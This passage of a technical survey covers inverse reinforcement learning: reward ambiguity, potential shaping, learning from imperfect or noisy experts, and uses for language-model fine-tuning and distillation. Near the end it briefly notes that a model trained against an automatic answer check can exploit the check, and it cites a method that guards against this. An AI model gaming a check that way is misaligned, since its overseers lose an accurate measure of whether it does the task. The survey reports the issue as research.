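The expert is optimal if no other action leads to better states on average, so P₁V must be at least PₐV in every state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this from the Bellman optimality condition. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's test:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

This test consists of one linear inequality for each state and each alternative action. More demonstrations can't add inequalities, because the test already uses the whole policy. If two rewards pass, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that the all-zero reward always passes, since it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore prefer small, mostly zero rewards that put a wide margin between the expert's action and the next best one. These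 preferences exclude the all-zero reward, but they are only a way of choosing among rewards that fit equally well.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, had already described another large family of reward changes that preserve the optimal policy. Each state s gets a number Φ(s), called its potential, and each move from s to s′ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. If the potential after the last step is zero, these terms cancel over an episode except for the starting potential. Every policy's value therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, this change, known as potential shaping, is the only one that preserves the optimal policy without further assumptions about the MDP.

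Shaping can do harm when the dynamics change. In the corridor, the true reward is 1 for each step the robot begins at the far end. If the drain has a potential of −1 and every other state has a potential of 0, the robot loses a point when it slips and regains it when it climbs out or the episode ends. An engineer who stores the shaped reward as a table of states and actions would enter the averages, which on the wet patch are −0.1 for creeping and −0.4 for striding.

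Now suppose a builder replaces the wet patch with a narrow gutter, and a striding robot usually steps over it. Creeping now lands the robot in the drain four times in ten, and striding once in ten. The table gives the total reward of a robot that creeps or strides at this point and otherwise acts like the expert:

| Reward | Old floor, creep | Old floor, stride | New floor, creep | New floor, stride |
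|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 per step at the far end | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| The same, with stored shaping | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 per creeping step outside the drain | 3.9 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

All four rewards make the expert optimal on the old floor. On the new floor, a robot that optimises the true reward strides, while one that optimises the stored table creeps and loses 0.3, because the table's penalties depended on the old slip rates. If the engineer had stored the shaping as a reward for moves between states, it would have been harmless on any floor. But the expert's behaviour on the old floor does not reveal whether striding is bad in itself or only because of where it used to lead.

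The last reward in the table represents an expert who wants quiet, and it also favours creeping on the new floor. If this is the true reward, a robot that strides to reach the far end sooner loses at least 0.7.

The problem remains if the learner matches the old demonstrations on the new floor. The total mismatch with the recordings is 0.3 for creeping and 1 for striding, so the learner creeps even if the expert would now stride.

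### Watching the expert under other dynamics

A demonstration on the new floor would exclude some of these rewards. Suppose the expert cares about both arrival and quiet, with weight w on arrival and 1 − w on quiet. On the old floor it creeps for every w. On the new floor, creeping is better than striding by 0.7 − w, so an expert who strides must have w ≥ 0.7. If the expert slipped 50 percentage points more often when creeping than when striding, that minimum would be 0.5. An engineer could narrow down w by watching the expert on a series of floors.

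An expert who acts partly at random can reveal more about the reward in each environment. The usual model is an entropy-regularised expert, who receives a bonus for varying its actions and so takes better actions more often, but not always. How often it takes each action then indicates how much better one action is than another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that demonstrations from such experts under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to an additive constant, which does not affect behaviour.

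*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose dynamics from a fixed list and ask the expert for demonstrations under them. The paper assumes an entropy-regularised expert and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. For each set of dynamics, the method calculates how strongly a small change in the weights would alter the expert's behaviour. Some changes have no effect, such as those that amount to potential shaping or concern states the expert can't reach, so no number of demonstrations under those dynamics can reveal them.

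The algorithm first collects demonstrations under each set of dynamics on the list in turn, until its estimate of the weights is roughly right. It then repeatedly chooses the dynamics that would add the most information where the estimate is still uncertain. Once there are enough demonstrations, the worst loss from optimising the inferred reward under any dynamics on the list shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. This rate does not depend on the length of the list, although a longer list makes the first phase longer.

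For dynamics outside the list, the bound has an extra term that more demonstrations cannot reduce. It comes from parts of the reward that affect behaviour under the new dynamics but not under any on the list. For AI alignment, this means that matching people's behaviour in one environment does not justify optimising an inferred reward in another. The demonstrations must also come from environments that reveal the parts of the reward that matter in the new one.

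Villin and colleagues tested this on random problems with 20 states, five actions and a varied list of ten dynamics. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics:

| Method | Worst loss |
|---|---|
| Choosing the dynamics from the start | 0.13 |
| Choosing after about three passes through the list | 0.14 |
| Taking the dynamics in turn | 0.20 |
| Cloning, one set of dynamics | 0.20 |
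| Inferring a reward, one set of dynamics | 0.24 |
| Optimising GAIL's reward, one set of dynamics | 0.96 |

With one set of dynamics, optimising an inferred reward did worse than copying the expert's actions. GAIL's reward did worst by far, as one might expect, because it becomes constant when the imitation succeeds.

In a second test, with 100 mazes, the version that chose its mazes from the start needed 20 demonstrations to reach the same loss as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes whose goals were blocked. In an open maze with no reachable goal, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable cells have the same reward.

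These problems are small. The analysis also assumes that the learner knows how random the expert is, and if that assumption is wrong, it adds an error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. For robots, a simulator makes it easy to change friction or mass, but a person still has to demonstrate the task after each change.

### Assumptions about the expert's mistakes

Suppose an expert creeps on nine of ten visits to a state and strides on the tenth. If the expert is optimal, the two actions must be equally good. If it chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to β times the action's value, creeping is better by ln 9 / β, which is 2.2 points for β = 1 and 0.22 for β = 10. If we know only that the expert loses at most half a point per episode through mistakes, either action could be the mistake. The recordings are the same in all these cases, so the inferred reward depends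 on an assumption about how the expert errs.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, replace the strict test of whether a reward fits with a score. For an expert that is supposed to be optimal, the score of a reward r is

J*(r) − J(πᴱ; r),

the best achievable value under r minus the expert's value. A score of zero means that r makes the expert optimal. Their example is a person who chooses a muffin over a cake or a soup. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup scores 0.01. A reward of 1 for the cake and 0 for the other two scores 1. The strict test rejects both, although the first is nearly right about the muffin. For an expert known to lose between L and U points, the score is the distance from the expert's loss under r to that range.

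The strict test is also impractical in large problems. Suppose there are S equally likely states, a single decision, and a reward of θ for action 1 and 0 for action 2 in every state. Every θ from 0 to 1 fits if the expert always takes action 1, but only θ = 0 fits if it takes action 2 in one state. To find the exact set of fitting rewards, a learner must therefore check the expert's action in every state. With a score, the one exception lowers the expert's expected reward by only θ/S, which is at most a millionth of a point in a problem with a million states.

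When planning is feasible, known dynamics make the score easy to estimate. The learner computes J*(r) by planning and estimates the expert's value by averaging r over the demonstrations. For a 100-step task with rewards between 0 and 1, about 740 demonstrations are enough to estimate the score of one proposed reward to within 5 points with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of states. Without the dynamics, even unlimited demonstrations may not be enough. If the expert always turns left and the proposed reward is for reaching a certain room, the score depends on whether a right turn leads there, and no demonstration includes a right turn.

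A good score is still not a reason to optimise a reward. The all-zero reward scores zero, yet it treats every choice as equally good. In the muffin example, swapping the values of the cake and the soup leaves the score at 0.01 but changes the best choice from cake to soup. The person's choice of a muffin doesn't show which of the two they prefer.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

Demonstrations often come from several people, none of whom is optimal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) ask the user to state a limit εₖ on how far each demonstrator k may fall short of the optimum. They keep the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit, so adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but not enlarge it. When the dynamics are known, these constraints are linear, and a linear program can search the set.

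If a weighted mix of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and the limits on their losses are small, the truly optimal policy is nearly the best under every reward that the limits don't exclude. The same can hold even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, but then each seriously wrong reward must violate at least one demonstrator's limit. This requires limits close to the demonstrators' actual losses, because a very loose limit excludes almost no rewards.

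Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that move the agent to another cell. Each demonstrator knew the right action at only one portal and ignored the others. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fits the combined behaviour of demonstrators who mostly ignored the portals.

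A constant reward has zero shortfall on this measure and satisfies every demonstrator's limit. The algorithm avoids it by choosing the reward within these limits that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse. The method therefore depends on judgements about how bad each demonstrator may be and which policy is clearly worse, neither of which comes from the demonstrations. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward.

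### Where the imitation guarantee stops

The guarantee on the imitation gap holds even if the learner never identifies the reward, but only for rewards in the assumed class. If the class consists of weighted sums of lane features, a learner can match a driver's use of the lanes and still follow other cars too closely.

Even the class of all rewards for states and actions omits goals that depend on history. Suppose a guard starts with one of two rooms at random and then alternates between them, returning to the same hallway each time. A robot that picks a room at random on every round has the same occupancy measure, because both choose each room half the time at every step. But the robot repeats a room on half of its rounds. To reward alternation, the designer would have to include the last room visited in the state.

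Matching also preserves the expert's mistakes, and a learner can't reliably do better without some knowledge of what is good.

The guarantee also concerns only averages, so it does not cover the expert's attitude to risk. Lazzati and Metelli address this by matching the whole distribution of returns, a return being the total reward of one episode. They compare two distributions using the Wasserstein distance, the average amount the returns must shift to turn one distribution into the other. If this distance is at most ε, the average returns differ by at most ε, and the averages over the worst tenth of episodes differ by at most 10ε.

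A policy that looks only at the current state and step may not be able to match the expert's distribution of returns. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point if a road is clear and 0 if it is blocked, each with probability one half. At a junction after the road, it chooses a path worth 0 or 1. An expert who wants a predictable result takes the path worth 1 only after a blocked road, so its return is always 1. A robot that doesn't remember the road ends with 0 or 2 half the time, however it chooses at the junction. The Wasserstein distance between its return distribution and the expert's is therefore 0.5.

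### Copying the expert's attitude to risk

Lazzati and Metelli's main algorithms let the policy depend on the reward collected so far. They require the reward itself, so they suit cases where the payoff is known, such as profit, and the expert's attitude to risk is not. RS-KT, the version for known transitions, works as follows:

1. Round each reward to a multiple of a small number θ.
2. Calculate the return of every demonstration and record how often each value occurs.
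3. Add the reward collected so far to the state.
4. Use the known dynamics to find the policy whose return distribution is closest to the recorded one.

The last step is a linear program similar to the one for matching occupancy measures. A good match exists because the learner could, in principle, average the expert's choices over all histories with the same current state and reward so far. The resulting policy has exactly the expert's return distribution, and rounding adds an error of at most Hθ.

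RS-BC, the version without known transitions, clones the expert on the same enlarged states. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the numbers of demonstrations that are enough for an error of ε are

RS-KT: H²/ε²

RS-BC: |S||A|H⁶/ε³.

With 20 states, two actions, ten steps and an error of 1, these formulas give 100 for RS-KT and 40 million for the other method. RS-KT needs so few because it estimates only the distribution of the return, a single number, and computes everything else from the dynamics. Both figures are upper bounds, and Lazzati and Metelli have no matching lower bounds, so the true difference may be smaller.

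They compared the algorithms on randomly generated problems with five steps. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the expert with 10,000 demonstrations:

| Problem | RS-KT | RS-BC | Cloning | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 states, expert uses history | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| The same, with coarser rounding | 0.106 | 0.022 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| 2 states, expert ignores history | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
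| 300 states, expert uses history | at most 0.016 | 0.166 | 0.174 | not tested |

Cloning and MIMIC-MD stopped improving when the expert used its history, because their policies could not represent that history. In the small problems, RS-BC did better than RS-KT despite having a much weaker bound, and RS-KT was more sensitive to rounding. RS-KT's advantage appeared with 300 states, where 10,000 demonstrations were too few for cloning on the enlarged states. The researchers did not run the full algorithm in that test because the linear program would have been slow. They instead measured the error in the recorded return distribution, which was 0.008. The full algorithm's error is at most twice that.

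If the reward is unknown, the learner has to match the return distribution for every possible reward at once. Lazzati and Metelli prove that with known transitions, on the order of |S||A|H³/ε² demonstrations are enough, or 40,000 in the example with 20 states and ten steps. But the result assumes the learner can find the best match among all policies, including those that depend on the full history. They leave open whether any algorithm can do this efficiently.

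## Does the analysis apply to language models, whose transitions are known exactly?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the text. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, illustrate this with a model that receives "The color of the sky" and adds "is" and then "blue". They call the transition "deterministic and known", but say the reward is missing because nobody has a formula for whether an answer is helpful or harmless.

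For language models, the demonstrations are answers written by people or by a stronger model. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to train on them, makes each recorded token as probable as possible. This is the log-loss cloning that Foster and colleagues analysed. Their better guarantee requires parameters to be shared across steps, and they note that transformers, the networks behind most language models, meet this requirement.

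This transition rule is more accurate than any physics engine, and the learner can restart from any text. But the rule applies only to text the model writes. If a user replies or a search engine returns a page, the next state again depends on an outside world that the learner has to model.

### Texts that never rejoin

Known transitions help a robot partly because different paths can lead to the same place. For example, the robot can climb out of the drain and still reach the far end. The following informal argument suggests that known transitions don't help a language model in this way.

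Suppose the prompt is "The soup is" and the expert adds three words. Of ten demonstrations, six read "hot and salty", three "hot but bland" and one "cold and bland". A learner that clones these frequencies starts with "hot" 90% of the time and continues with "and" in two thirds of those cases, so it writes "hot and salty" with probability 0.6. All three texts therefore appear at their recorded frequencies, and cloning matches the recorded occupancy measure exactly at every step. A learner that uses the transitions to match that measure arrives at the same policy. Knowing the transitions doesn't help here because all the randomness comes from the expert, whereas in the drone example the world caused an accidental split in the recordings, which known dynamics could correct.

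If the learner writes "warm", every text it can then reach begins with "warm", and no demonstration does. The mismatch is the same whatever it writes next, so matching can't distinguish "warm and salty" from "warm and but". The sentence may still turn out well, but the learner can't return to a state that the expert visited, which is the kind of recovery that MIMIC-MD exploits.

A new prompt causes the same difficulty. In the stepping-stone example, the learner could infer the right jump because it led to stones that appeared in later recordings. After a new prompt, the expert's token and a wrong token both lead to texts that no recording contains.

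The quadratic growth that MIMIC-MD reduces does not arise here either, at least when the expert is deterministic and the learner stores the recorded answers. Each demonstration contains the whole answer to its prompt, so the learner loses reward only on prompts it has not seen. With M possible prompts, the earlier calculation bounds the expected gap by 0.37MH/N, which is linear in the horizon. Knowing the transitions can't improve this rate if the answers to different prompts are unrelated.

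Real prompts rarely repeat, so a useful learner has to generalise, which weakens the argument. If the reward depends only on the last word, a learner that starts with "warm" can still end with "salty" 60% of the time, as the expert does. The argument also weakens if the model is too small to copy every demonstration. As with the two floor markings, matching then favours the mistake that causes a mismatch at fewer steps, which here is a mistake at the last word.

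Designers can also change the available actions. *SequenceMatch* (2023) adds a backspace, which lets the model delete a token that led it away from text like the training data. The method improved on maximum-likelihood training in text generation and arithmetic.

### What the learner's own text can add

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) describe the same tree of texts in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. The usual argument for interaction is that a learner can see its mistakes and learn to recover from them. They note that this argument does not seem to apply unless the model can backtrack.

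They also prove that a linear version of SPIN, a method that trains a model to prefer the expert's answers to its own, has the same average update as cloning. The term from the model's own answers averages to the gradient of their total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. For human comparisons between answers, they prove that learning a reward and then optimising it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly, provided that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and optimisation is exact.

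In practice, generating text during training helped. Swamy and colleagues used two methods to train models to summarise posts, with the same comparisons, starting model and optimiser for both. The offline method fitted the policy to the comparisons. The online method trained a reward model on them, sampled 25 summaries per prompt, and trained the policy on the ones the reward model ranked best and worst. The online method won more often when GPT-4o judged the summaries. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely improved its results, so the advantage did not seem to come from the extra samples alone.

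Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A learner that first finds a simple reward only has to consider policies that are good under simple rewards. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. This fits the exception for rewards that generalise across texts, although the experiment used comparisons rather than demonstrations.

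Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of being able to recover from mistakes in a small artificial problem. The agent had to move along a row of states, and one action in ten went wrong. When the agent could return to the row after a mistake, training on its own attempts raised its success rate by more than 11% over training on demonstrations alone. When it could not, as in text, the difference was much smaller and within the margin of error.

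### Inferring a reward from demonstrated answers

Wulfmeier and colleagues also applied inverse reinforcement learning to real language models, which were small by current standards. Their main method adds a penalty to the cloning loss:

−log π(a | s) + λ · (v(s) + log π(a | s) − γv(s′))²

Here v is a learned estimate of how well the text will turn out, s′ is the text after adding token a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, this is ordinary cloning. The penalty links each choice to its consequences, but it needs only the recorded texts.

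On English-to-German translation, the method raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 32.3 to 34.6 with the λ that did best in validation. Mixing in the model's own translations did not raise it further, and both mixtures tested scored 34.5 with λ chosen the same way. On school mathematics problems, the model's own text improved accuracy only slightly but made the answers more varied. Sampling was also slow, taking more than twice as long as the update itself for the smallest model.

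The model's own text was more useful for learning a reward. When training included some of it, the inferred reward for a summary had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a standard measure of summary quality, compared with −0.05 for a cloned model. For mathematics, the inferred reward's correlation with accuracy was only 0.17, perhaps because the accuracy measure depends only on the final number.

More recent methods compare texts by their features, much as Abbeel and Ng did for driving. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) use the internal activations of a frozen copy of the language model as features. For each prompt, the model generates several short continuations, and training reduces the squared distance between their average features and those of the expert's recorded continuation. A continuation gets more reward if its features resemble the expert's and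 less if they resemble those of the model's other continuations.

On coding and translation, this method outperformed cloning and was competitive with reinforcement learning that used a program to check answers, though it needed no such program itself. The training continuations were only eight tokens long, but the improvement in feature matching persisted in longer texts. Jelassi and colleagues point out that if the features are rich enough to identify the whole distribution of texts, feature matching and cloning have the same ideal solution. In that case, the advantage must come from how the two methods behave with limited data, imperfect training or a model that can't fit the expert.

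Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, use just eight features, including length, topic, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method, PARED, works like GAIL, with a simple discriminator that sees only these features. The demonstrations were answers that GPT-5.1 wrote for adults or children. The table shows how often the trained three-billion-parameter model beat its original version, leaving out ties:

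| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| PARED | 64.6% | 72.1% |
| Cloning, then PARED | 65.5% | 85.8% |

With few demonstrations, learning a reward over eight features worked better than cloning the answers. With more, cloning was the better of the two on its own, and PARED improved the cloned model further. But PARED also used information that the demonstrations don't contain, because another language model scored helpfulness and harmlessness. Maximising the average of those two scores after cloning lowered the win rate from 79.0% to 73.8%, so the demonstrations did help determine how PARED used the scores. The judge that picked the winning answers was also a language model, and it may share preferences with the one that supplied the scores.

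In some tasks, a program can check part of what matters, such as whether the final answer is correct. *Right in the Right Way* (Wiliński et al., 2026) combines such a check with a discriminator trained on demonstrations, which helps keep the model from exploiting the check.

### When the expert makes random mistakes

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a teacher model indicates what it would have written at each position, much as the expert does in DAgger. This often works better than cloning the teacher's answers, even when the two models have the same architecture and the student should be able to represent the teacher's policy.

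Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer noise as an explanation in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*. They assume each teacher token comes from a clean expert with probability 1 − η and from a noise distribution with probability η. The student has to match the clean expert, whose policy belongs to a finite class Π.

Recordings of such a teacher lose their value quickly as answers get longer. With 5% noise, about one 100-token answer in 170 contains no noisy token, and about one 200-token answer in 28,500. A noisy token can also lead to a text that the clean expert would never have written, and the rest of the recording then continues from there. For a deterministic clean expert, cloning needs on the order of

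log|Π| / (ε(1 − η)^(H+2))

recorded answers, even if the student knows the noise level and distribution. Here ε is the allowed squared Hellinger distance between the student's and the clean expert's complete answers. Sriraman and colleagues prove that no method using only recordings can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case.

If the student writes the text and the teacher only labels it, a noisy label affects one position and leaves the text unchanged. Their algorithm NAIL gives every candidate policy a weight, writes with the weighted mixture, and raises the weights of candidates that made the teacher's labels probable. If the noise is known, it needs at most on the order of

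H² log|Π| / (ε²(1 − η)²)

rounds, and the clean expert may be random. Their lower bound grows linearly with H, so the best dependence on length is still open.

A variant works with unknown noise if the clean expert is deterministic. It assumes that the noise level is at most α and that the noise gives no token a probability above ρ. The right token then has a probability of at least 1 − α, and the noise adds at most αρ to any wrong one. If the first number is larger, the variant needs on the order of

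log|Π| / (ε(1 − α(1 + ρ))²)

rounds, regardless of length. With α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, this is only 12% more than without noise.

The experiments used simplified versions of NAIL that train a network by gradient descent. The main difference from standard on-policy distillation is that the student always writes its most probable token during training instead of sampling. One task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. With a clean teacher, cloning learned fastest. A noisy teacher made its first error with probability 0.2 at each token and wrote only noise after that. With this teacher, cloning and standard distillation learned nothing from more than a million interactions, while both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy.

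The other task was solving school mathematics problems, with a teacher of one billion parameters and a student of 270 million. The clean teacher solved 59.89% of the problems. The researchers made it noisy by sampling its tokens much more randomly, which reduced its score to zero. Only one version of NAIL learned anything from this noisy teacher. With the clean teacher, every method that queried it did substantially better than cloning, so noise can't be the only reason queries help. The student was smaller than the teacher and may not have been able to represent its policy. Viano and colleagues also found that queries help in that case.

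These gains come from querying the teacher. Exact transitions make it easy for the student to write the texts, but the lower bound for recordings compares experts in the same environment, so a student that knew the transitions but couldn't query the teacher would presumably still face that exponential bound. Querying is easy when the teacher is another model, but a person who has written a few thousand example answers can't also label every token of a million new ones.
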